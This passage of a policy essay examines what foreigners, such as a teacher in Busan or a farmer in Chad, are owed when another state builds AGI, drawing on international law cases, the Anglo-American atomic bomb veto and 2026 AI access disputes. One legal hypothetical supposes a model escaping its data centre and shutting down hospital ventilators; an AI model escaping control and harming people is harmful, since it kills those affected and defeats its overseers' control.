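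In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Cohen and Sabel also deny that global justice applies only once a global state exists. They argue that those creating such an authority must already do more than meet humanitarian standards. If so, the people building an AGI project that might govern the world would owe foreigners more than safety while they build it.

### Forbidding subjugation now

A statist who values self-determination has a better reply. If a people has a right to govern itself, no other people may take that right away, whatever technology it uses. An American project that subjugated South Korea would violate this right, and the United States can recognise this today without giving South Koreans a vote.

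In one respect, this would restrain the project more than a shared vote would. South Koreans would be a tiny minority in a worldwide vote, so a global majority could decide that the project should run their country, perhaps because everyone else wanted cheap Korean chips. A democrat who cared only about the vote would have to accept the result, but someone who believed in the self-determination of peoples would reject it, as Stilz rejects the annexation of part of Germany by referendum.

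How much the prohibition protects the teacher depends on what it forbids. If it forbids only *using* a decisive advantage to rule others, the United States could gain one and promise not to use it. She would then depend on the goodwill of every future president to keep that promise, and republicans object to that kind of dependence. If it forbids *having* a decisive advantage, she is much safer, but the United States might have to slow its project down, share the technology or give up superintelligence. Americans might reasonably refuse unless China accepted the same limit. A worldwide electorate eager for new medicines might have asked less of Americans.

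Someone also has to decide what the prohibition covers. Sending troops to Seoul would plainly break it. It is less clear whether the United States would break it by advising South Korea's ministers through an AI so persuasive that they almost always agreed, or by threatening to switch off the systems that ran their ports. The US government would be tempted to call such actions mere influence, and South Koreans would be better placed to judge whether they still governed themselves. A statist who wants the prohibition to work therefore has a reason to hear from them before the project becomes too powerful, even though the prohibition gives them no vote.

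### Tying the project's hands in advance

The remaining reply is to bind the project by treaty while other countries still have bargaining power. This suits statists, because a treaty is an agreement between peoples, and Rawls thought peoples should be equal parties to the agreements that bind them. It also gives cosmopolitans part of what they want, because if South Korea has to agree to the terms, South Koreans get a say through their government before anyone in Washington rules them.

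The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted such a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He modelled his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation governments set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that bought into the project later could get votes too.

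Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most important ones, such as what the AGI should aim at and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block them. MacAskill also wants physical protection against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the model's weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. If South Korea could use a kill switch by itself, it would have something close to a veto.

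Under this plan, the teacher would get a real say, though an indirect one and much smaller than an American's, and some protection against a dictator. A footnote to Forethought's note on world government supposes that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If it took four such leaders to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four had those ambitions would be 0.16 percent. Four leaders would be safer than one, but that figure is too optimistic because it assumes that their ambitions are unrelated, when the same prize would tempt all of them at once.

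A farmer in Chad would do much worse. If her country continued not to train frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent of shares set aside for countries in good standing. If nearly every country qualified, Chad's part would be roughly 0.04 percent of the project. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, so she would share in the benefits without having a say. Chad would also find it harder to resist a coalition than to resist the United States alone because, as Forethought points out, a coalition would have more force and could control the whole supply chain for chips.

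MacAskill admits that the plan is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions. It looks much like the institution Nagel predicted, which begins unjustly because it needs the strongest states' acceptance. The draft tries to provide for the later reform that Nagel hoped for by requiring permanent arrangements to replace the initial ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But if the founders had a decisive advantage by then, the other countries could no longer refuse their terms.

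Forethought gives another reason for not extending control to everyone. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from a coalition of 800 million people to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten. This is a fair point about including a variety of moral views in the decision, but it doesn't answer the farmer's complaint that other people would be governing her without asking her.

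The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes instead to leave AGI to companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them, which he calls open global investment. Foreigners who bought voting shares would get a say and part of the profits, and governments, pension funds or charities could buy shares for people who couldn't afford them. Bostrom estimates that this would spread influence slightly more equally than an American government project would. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. Control of a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96.

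But an investor's say depends on money. The teacher might have a little through her pension fund, and the farmer would have none unless somebody bought it for her, although both could lose their lives. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives.

Shares would also protect foreigners least when they most needed protection. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a product. Bostrom proposes that it promise not to seize the company, and that the company's data centres be spread across several countries to make seizure harder. But if the company came close to a decisive advantage, the government would have an enormous incentive to take it over, and Forethought expects that it would. A Korean shareholder could then sue in an American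 court for the value of her shares.

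## What international law gives people exposed to another state's projects

A teacher in Busan who owns no shares, and so can't sue as a shareholder, would have to rely on international law. Lawyers handled similar cases long before AI, because governments have tested bombs upwind of other countries, approved factories on shared rivers and built nuclear power stations within reach of foreign coasts.

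These cases show what governments have accepted, which may differ from what people are owed. Governments make international law themselves, by signing treaties and through custom, meaning practices they follow because they believe the law requires them. Strong governments influence both more than weak ones do. International law once permitted conquest and colonial rule, and few people now think that made them right. So a cosmopolitan can accept that the law denies foreigners a vote and still call that unjust, while a statist can say that any hearing it grants them is more than they are owed. The cases are better evidence of what is workable. If governments already consult foreigners about dangerous projects within their own borders, statists can't object that a duty to do so is unprecedented.

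### Fallout over Australia

Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Their case is unusually close to the teacher's because France was developing a strategic technology on its own territory for its own security, and the fallout fell on people who had no vote in France.

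In the International Court of Justice case *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Interim Protection* (1973), Australia claimed a right to decide for itself "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". This is the strongest claim on the ladder, a veto, at least over any test that dropped fallout on Australia. The claim didn't depend on how dangerous the fallout was, which helped Australia because its own radiation advisers had reported from 1967 to 1972 that the tests did not endanger Australians' health. France quoted those reports and argued that without proven damage it had broken no law. It also refused to appear before the Court, partly because its acceptance of the Court's authority excluded disputes about national defence.

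In June 1973 the International Court of Justice ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. The Court required only that the evidence could not rule out irreparable damage, and it made no finding that the fallout was harmful. An AGI project would easily meet that standard. New Zealand won a similar order by the same vote in *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973). But the Court declined to give interim protection to Australia's wider claims, such as a right to live in a world without atmospheric tests. One of the dissenters, Judge Ignacio-Pinto, asked how Australia's will alone could deprive France of its right to act on its own territory. The Court never answered this question, which a statist would also ask about a national AGI project.

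France ignored the order and held two more series of tests, in 1973 and 1974. Its president announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere, since France was ready to test underground. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Australia now had what it wanted, so there was nothing left to decide. Australia had asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful as well as to stop them, but the majority treated the declaration as only a means of stopping them. Fiji, which was closer to the tests than Australia, had asked to join the case, and its request lapsed when the case ended. The Court therefore never decided whether a state may drop fallout on a country that objects.

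The International Court of Justice held that a public commitment by a head of state can bind the country if he intends it to, even if nobody negotiated it or gave anything in return. Australia's attorney-general had told his own Senate that France's statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests gave Australia no legal protection, but the judges disagreed. By the same reasoning, if an American president solemnly promised never to use AGI to rule another country, the promise might legally bind later presidents. That would protect the teacher better than goodwill would, but the president could choose not to make the promise, and courts read such promises narrowly. When France began a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The judges refused because their earlier ruling had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

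### Notice and consultation, but no veto

The International Law Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out what states owe one another before any harm occurs. The articles cover activities that could cause "significant" harm in another country, meaning harm that is more than detectable but not necessarily serious. They apply to private companies' projects as well as governments' own, and to unlikely disasters as well as probable lesser harms. In these respects they would suit an American AGI lab well.

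Suppose the United States followed the articles and South Korea was at risk. The steps would be these:

1. Washington would require the project to get a permit, and would assess the danger to other countries before granting one (Articles 6 and 7).
2. If the assessment found a significant risk, Washington would send it to Seoul with the technical information behind it, then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding (Article 8).
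3. Either government could demand consultations on how to reduce the risk, and both would have to negotiate in good faith (Article 9).
4. If they couldn't agree, Washington could approve the project anyway, but it would still have to take South Korea's interests into account.

The Commission explained that it included the last step to deny other states a veto, but it also insisted that the consultations must not be a formality. If Washington never sent a notice, Seoul could ask for one, and Washington would have to justify any refusal in writing (Article 11). During the talks that followed, Seoul could request precautions and, where appropriate, a pause in the project. This would put South Korea's government on the fourth rung of the ladder, a hearing that must be answered.

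The teacher herself would get slightly less. Article 13 would require governments to inform the people at risk, including those in other countries, and "ascertain their views". The Commission wanted people whose lives might be affected to "be heard by those responsible for making the ultimate decisions", but it didn't say that the decision-makers must answer each of them. It also let states choose how to inform and consult people, so she might have to send her objection through her own government.

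The articles also judge a project's risk by what a properly informed observer would have seen, so a lab could not escape them by sincerely underestimating the danger. If two governments disagreed about the risk and couldn't agree on another way to resolve the dispute, either could insist on a fact-finding commission, with one member from each side and a chair from neither country. Both governments would have to consider the commission's findings in good faith but would not be bound by them.

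A state with an AGI project would rely heavily on Article 14, which lets it withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. It must still provide as much information as it can, and the International Law Commission gave as examples a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. The state could therefore withhold the model's design from Seoul but would still have to inform it of the danger.

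The larger weakness is that the articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the International Law Commission's work on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's page on the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on it as of 2015, and governments have not concluded one since. Some of the articles restate duties that already bind states as customary law, but others were proposals. A dispute over a paper mill soon showed that the provision for hearing the public was probably one of the proposals.

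### A mill on the river and a reactor by the sea

Uruguay approved two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border with Argentina. Only one was built, and Argentines across the river feared that it would pollute the water. Argentina sued, and in April 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state is "obliged to use all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant environmental damage to another state. The *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 29* from GNHRE, a network of scholars and lawyers who work on human rights and the environment, quotes this passage. The court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border, but it left the assessment's contents largely to each state.

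Argentina, relying partly on Article 13, argued that Uruguay also had to consult the people on the Argentine side who lived near the mill. The judges found no such duty in any of the instruments Argentina cited. They added that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks, so the point did not affect the result. Uruguay did break its treaty with Argentina by approving the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. The Court considered declaring the breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

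The ruling gives cosmopolitans little support. The residents had a claim, through their government, not to suffer significant pollution, and Argentina had a claim to be informed, but the residents themselves gained no right to a say. However, the judges considered only the instruments Argentina had cited, and a treaty can grant such a right even if general international law doesn't.

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that binds most European countries and Canada, gives people a right to comment on some projects in other countries. A member that plans a project likely to cause significant harm across a border must give the public in the affected country an opportunity to take part in the assessment "equivalent" to the one its own public gets. It must then take due account of the comments and send the other government its decision with reasons. Individuals can therefore take part without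 sharing a state with the people who decide. This right covers only the assessment, so a German who comments on a French reactor still has no vote in France.

Britain approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the Somerset coast, in 2013. It didn't notify other countries under the treaty because it judged that significant harm abroad was unlikely. A German member of parliament and an Irish environmental group complained to the committee that monitors the treaty. Another Irish organisation, An Taisce, sued in the English courts and lost, because the judges accepted the government's view that a severe accident was too unlikely to count. But in 2016 the committee found that Britain should have notified other countries, because nobody could rule out significant harm to them from a severe accident. Britain invited their comments in 2017, while construction continued.

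The dispute was about a disaster that everyone agreed was improbable, as many people think an AGI catastrophe is. The government running the project estimated the risk, and that estimate also determined whether foreigners could comment at all. If Washington could decide in the same way that AGI posed no significant risk abroad, the teacher would lose her chance to be heard when she most needed to dispute the estimate.

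A South Korean couldn't use the Espoo Convention to comment on an American AGI project. The United States signed the treaty in 1991 but never ratified it, so it isn't bound, and South Korea isn't a member. The treaty's list of hazardous projects also doesn't mention AI. It does include large thermal power stations, so if a member built a large gas plant to run an AGI data centre, people across the border might be able to comment on the plant's emissions, but not on the AGI.

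### Does software have physical consequences?

The International Law Commission's articles have a similar problem. Article 1 limits them to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this phrase to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy, since almost every such policy has some effect abroad. The phrase would clearly exclude a complaint by the teacher that AGI had taken her job or made South Korea dependent on American suppliers.

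If AGI killed her, the harm would be physical. But the Commission also said that the activity itself must have a physical quality, and that the harm must flow from that quality. Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The risk that the weapons will blow up by accident counts, because it comes from their explosive properties, but the risk that a state will fire them at somebody doesn't.

An American lawyer could say that this leaves out nearly everything people fear from AGI. A data centre has physical effects, such as heat, but if a model escaped from it and shut down ventilators in Busan, the patients would die because of what the software did. A Korean lawyer could reply that an escape is much more like an accidental explosion than a decision to attack, because escapes and explosions are both accidents that come from something inherently dangerous. The Korean lawyer could add that the Commission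 wanted to exclude harm from economic policy, not deaths caused by machines.

The Korean lawyer explains the articles' purpose better, though the American lawyer is closer to their wording. The Commission was thinking of fumes, floods and radiation, and in 2001 it had little reason to decide whether a program could count. On either reading, the articles wouldn't cover a deliberate use of AGI to subjugate South Korea. Other rules forbid that, including the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force.

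Article 18 leaves those other rules in place, and one of them could help the teacher more than the articles do. After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned them. It said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That rule isn't limited to harm carried by smoke or water, but it does require knowledge, so a government that had seen its own lab's test results would be in a weaker legal position than one that had not. That could tempt governments not to look, although the Commission's articles require a state to make reasonable efforts to find out which activities are dangerous.

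The United States has resisted extending this rule to computers. In a 2021 statement to the United Nations on cyber operations, it said it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation. That position carries some weight, because customary international law depends on what states accept.

### When Americans were the ones exposed

Americans took a different view when they were the victims. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted south and damaged farms in Washington State. Arbitrators held Canada responsible and ordered the smelter to stop causing damage there. Lawyers still cite the case as a foundation of the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

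An older dispute fits AI even better. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that attacked the Union's merchant ships for the Confederacy. The United States said that Britain had failed to take due care to stop it. Britain answered that a government owed only the care it ordinarily used in its domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the United States argued for diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state exercising it. The arbitrators seem to have found the American standard more persuasive. They also criticised Britain for overlooking a state's duty to amend its laws when they are too weak.

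If that standard applied to AGI, the United States would owe foreigners more care than almost any other country would, because it is so powerful and the technology is so dangerous. It couldn't use the lack of an AGI law from Congress as an excuse. The *Alabama* dispute was about a neutral country's duties in wartime, so it isn't a direct precedent. But the United States won $15.5 million from Britain in 1872 by arguing that a government has some responsibility for a dangerous machine that a private company builds on its territory, which makes it awkward for an American official to deny that responsibility now.

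### From the climate to AI

The most important recent ruling on the duty to prevent harm is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly requested. The opinion isn't binding, but it gives the Court's view of what the law already requires. The judges held unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, even though every country contributes to that harm and no particular flood can be traced to a single source of emissions. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies. Countries that suffer damage may be entitled to compensation if they can show a sufficient causal link.

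After the opinion, it is hard to argue that the duty applies only between neighbours, as when a factory's pollution kills an orchard across the border. The teacher's complaint is like an islander's, since in both cases private companies in powerful countries are creating a danger that reaches everyone. But the climate judges could rely on decades of widely accepted science and on treaties that nearly every country had joined, and AGI has neither. They were also interpreting duties to protect the environment, and an AI that killed people without harming the environment would not obviously break those.

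In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (October 2025), the American law professors Martin and Kelly cite the climate opinion as support for the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that people facing a risk of enormous harm should act to reduce it even if scientists can't yet say how likely it is. They think the principle is "surely applicable" to AGI and would require states to build international rules for frontier research, including rules on the conditions in which labs work. They compare the precautions they have in mind to those taken by laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses.

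They find that no existing instrument does this. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the European Union's AI Act, both from 2024, don't address AGI specifically, and broader efforts try to cover issues ranging from copyright to war. They propose a separate treaty that would regulate only the development of frontier AI and AGI and require its members to report and submit to verification. They admit that cheating would be much harder to detect than with nuclear weapons. They consider the Biological Weapons Convention a more realistic comparison. It has 189 members and weak enforcement, but they argue that it has still reduced the danger.

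Their use of the precautionary principle is more of an analogy than they suggest. The best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Courts have also been wary of letting states act on uncertain dangers. Hungary tried to abandon a dam project on the Danube because of its environmental risks, but the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary could have dealt with such a vague danger by other means.

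The treaty might also protect the teacher without consulting her. Martin and Kelly suggest that it could start among the countries that lead in AI, as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests started with a few nuclear powers in 1963. South Korea might join those talks, but a farmer in Chad would have to rely on other countries' judgment of what was safe enough.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on AI risk has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, although AI harms cross borders and liability law mostly doesn't. Even in small cases, it can be unclear which country's courts and laws apply, as when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any single state could pay. Tran finds possible models in nuclear accident conventions and vaccine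 injury funds, which can compensate people without requiring proof of negligence, but doesn't propose a particular scheme because countries racing to build AI have little reason to agree on one.

Chesterman (2021) warned in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that dangerous AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction, and proposed an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Governments have not created it. South Korea would also struggle to bring the United States before an international court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, so South Korea would need American consent or a treaty that covered the dispute.

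### Whose claim is it?

Most of this law concerns what states owe each other. As GNHRE's commentary points out, the duty to prevent harm doesn't by itself give individuals abroad any rights against the government responsible. If South Korea's government decided not to complain because it wanted cheap American AI, the teacher would have no claim under that duty. This fits Rawls's view of peoples much better than cosmopolitanism.

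Human rights law might give a foreigner a claim of her own, if she can come under a state's jurisdiction without entering its territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that this happens when a state effectively controls an activity on its territory that violates the rights of people elsewhere. The United Nations committee on children's rights later took a similar view of carbon emissions, adding that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable. If an American AGI killed people in Busan, they would probably fall under American jurisdiction by either test.

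The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in April 2024, when it rejected a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against 33 countries. It dismissed the claim against Portugal because the six had not first gone to the Portuguese courts, and the claims against the other 32 countries for lack of jurisdiction. The judges worried that accepting jurisdiction could mean a state owed duties to people practically anywhere in the world. A statist would share that worry, but an AGI project could endanger people practically anywhere, so it seems odd to treat the number of people at risk as a reason to owe them less.

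The United States has ratified none of the treaties behind these rulings. The teacher's most practical right might come from Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles, which requires a state to open its courts and other procedures to foreigners at risk on the same terms as its own people. She could then challenge the project in an American court as a Californian could, but if American law gave Californians no way to challenge it, Article 15 would give her none either.

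### Which side the law supports

None of these cases gives foreigners a vote, and the International Law Commission expressly refused them a veto. Australia came closest to getting one, but the Court avoided the question. Cosmopolitans can't use these cases to show that governments already recognise a right to share in decisions as equals.

The law is a bigger problem for statists who think foreigners are owed only humane treatment. Under the Espoo Convention, Irish people may comment on a British reactor because the reactor could harm them, even though they pay no British taxes, obey no British laws and have no part in British self-government. Governments that joined the convention accepted that, at least for some projects, exposure to harm is a sufficient reason for a hearing. That principle is close to the norms of inclusion that Cohen and Sabel defend.

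A statist can answer that these foreigners are only witnesses who help to prevent harm. That fairly describes much of the Commission's work, but it explains less well why the Espoo Convention requires equal treatment of the two publics. If the only aim were to collect information, a government could ask a few foreign experts and leave everybody else out.

A stronger reason not to expect the same for AGI is that countries accept these duties largely because they expect to benefit from them as well as owe them. Germany wants a say about French reactors and knows that France will want one about German chemical plants. Very few countries will ever have an AGI project that could worry Americans, so the United States would be giving hearings without receiving any. The law is also weakest where states think their security is at stake. France ignored the Court's order, and Article 14 makes an allowance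 for security. An AGI project would be a security project almost by definition. Britain did get a formal veto over the use of an American weapon, the atomic bomb, in the 1943 Quebec Agreement, but it got the veto by bargaining rather than through a court.

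## What allies have obtained by bargaining

Many statists would accept bargaining as the proper way for foreigners to gain influence. Governments look after their own people, so if South Korea wants a say over an American AGI project, it can offer Washington something in return. The schoolteacher in Busan would then have whatever influence her government obtained for her. Britain's veto over the atomic bomb is a good test of this approach, because the documents show what Britain gave in exchange for the veto and how it lost that veto.

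### What Britain brought to the bomb

British scientists took an early lead. According to *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945), issued on the day Hiroshima was bombed, a committee of British scientists saw a reasonable chance by the summer of 1941 of making a bomb before the war ended. That October President Roosevelt suggested coordinating the two countries' work or even running it jointly. By 1942 the project needed enormous factories. Britain had none to spare and was within range of German bombers, so the two governments decided to build the factories in America.

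The process was less smooth than their statement suggests. Churchill was slow to take up Roosevelt's offer, and the Americans soon overtook the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" that would soon give Britain no bargaining power. By early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing most of what they knew. They resumed partly because a few British physicists could still help them, and partly because Churchill kept pressing Roosevelt.

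Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other and to "not use it against third parties without each other's consent". They also needed each other's consent to tell anyone else about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists in the same field would share their research freely, but the committee would decide case by case what to share about building large plants, which Britain would need to know to make its own bombs. Churchill also let Roosevelt set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war.

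Britain now had a formal veto, the strongest claim on the ladder, over a weapon Americans had almost entirely paid for. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a US official, Robert Lovett, later told two senators that one reason for the clause was Britain's fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. The teacher could give much the same reason for wanting a say over AGI. But the Belgians and the Dutch were just as exposed and got no veto. Canada supplied uranium and ran part of the project but got only a seat on the committee.

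Britain also used its position to keep other countries out. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the project's British code name, the two leaders rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb, which was aimed at an international agreement on how to control it.

### Churchill's consent

In April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, Britain's military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb. Churchill and Anderson briefly discussed what form Britain's consent should take, and Churchill initialled the consent on 1 July. On 4 July, at the Pentagon, Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed to the bomb's use against Japan, according to Bundy and Makins (1945), in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. The consent did not name a city or limit the number of bombs.

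Historians disagree about whether Britain could have refused. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes two established views. Britain's official historians thought the British knew their opinion hardly mattered and agreed in the hope of earning cooperation after the war. Other historians think Churchill wanted the bomb for its effect on the Soviet Union, and supported using it in the war because that was his best argument for keeping Britain in the project.

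Hymans objects that both views treat Britain as a single actor. Churchill refused to inform the full Cabinet or the military chiefs, and when Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Anderson and two other close advisers had doubts about how the Americans would use the bomb. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

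The British public knew nothing about it either. Statists usually treat a government's influence as its people's influence, which may be fair when a treaty is public. But if South Korea's president had a secret veto over an American AGI project, a South Korean teacher might be safer without having any more say than a British schoolteacher had over Hiroshima.

### How Britain lost cooperation and then the veto

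At their 1944 meeting, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it. In November 1945, President Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British then announced that they would build their own large reactors and asked for American help. According to Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, American officials worried about putting plutonium plants in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. They also argued that a new secret agreement would undermine talks at the United Nations on controlling atomic energy.

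The committee reached deadlock in April 1946. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, Truman says he told Attlee he would never have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it meant helping Britain build an atomic plant. Attlee answered that British scientists had joined the American project believing they could use its findings. He also pointed out that the two countries' continuing cooperation over uranium mainly benefited the United States.

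The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, enacted that August, barred Americans from exchanging information with any other nation on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Its exception for international arrangements covered only those made after it became law, so the Quebec Agreement didn't count. Douglas (1947), the American ambassador, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that the British foreign secretary had told him in June 1947 that people in London felt the United States had not kept its wartime promises.

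Roosevelt had found it easy to grant the British a veto because he kept the agreement secret from Congress, whose atomic energy committee first heard the terms in May 1947. Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper wanted the veto abolished. On Goldsmith's view of officials as the voters' agents, their objection was reasonable, because Roosevelt had given a foreign government control over American defence without asking anybody who could have authorised it.

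Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. The two countries had been dividing new ore equally, and Britain, which had no large plants to use it in, had stockpiled more than 3,000 tons while the American bomb programme ran short. American officials reopened talks at the end of 1947 to get the ore and end Britain's veto. Vandenberg said that if the talks failed, he would propose conditions on postwar aid to Britain.

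Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft for Congress's atomic energy committee, describes how the British negotiators gave way. They had arrived with orders not to ship any of their ore, but the Americans told them that no Western country would be safe if the United States couldn't make enough bombs. An arrangement dated 7 January 1948 dropped the consent clause and gave the United States most of the stockpile and two years' output from the mines of the Belgian Congo. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

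Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, during the Korean War, after press reports suggested that Truman might use the bomb in China. According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Truman told Attlee he wouldn't consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it better. The next day's joint communiqué expressed only Truman's desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials later asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

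In seven years Britain went from having a veto, to a promise of consultation that lasted about a day, to only a hope of being told. The United States restored close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and again had something to offer.

### Access to frontier models in 2026

American allies have had a similar experience with AI, but much faster. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), recounts how Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted both restrictions.

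The fifteen countries had gained the use of a model, which is worth having because a hospital, for example, can use a strong model to find holes in its own software before an attacker does. But they had gained no say in how the model was designed, and they couldn't even be sure of keeping their access to it.

According to the Carnegie study, how much worse this could get depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or freely available ones. Combining the two gives four scenarios. The most worrying for allies is "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States would then have the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. Allies might lobby for special access, especially for their government agencies, but the public would get very little. In the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access",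 "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slower, the gap is smaller, or both.

Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to control something the AI supply chain can't do without. They think this would help in almost any future, especially those where AI most threatens middle powers. South Korea is well placed because its companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But Anderson's warning about a dwindling asset also applies to Korean memory. If AGI helped American engineers design a substitute, South Korea could lose its influence just as the project became most dangerous.

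Countries with less to offer could bargain together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Like a trade union, such a group would be weakened if its members accepted separate deals. Washington could offer South Korea guaranteed access if it left the group, and Seoul might find that hard to refuse. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

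### Declarations without the United States

Governments with little to trade can still make their views known. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, describes a meeting of leaders at the United Nations in September. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

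In November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. If the companies keep their word, the alerts could move people in some countries up to the third rung, the claim to be informed. The promises don't give foreigners a hearing that anyone must answer.

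American officials have given several reasons for resisting stronger rules. Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). His administration complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape those bodies' standards.

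The worry about China is a much better argument against slowing down unilaterally than against warning other countries when a model escapes. The complaint about international bodies doesn't apply to hearings that Washington held under its own law.

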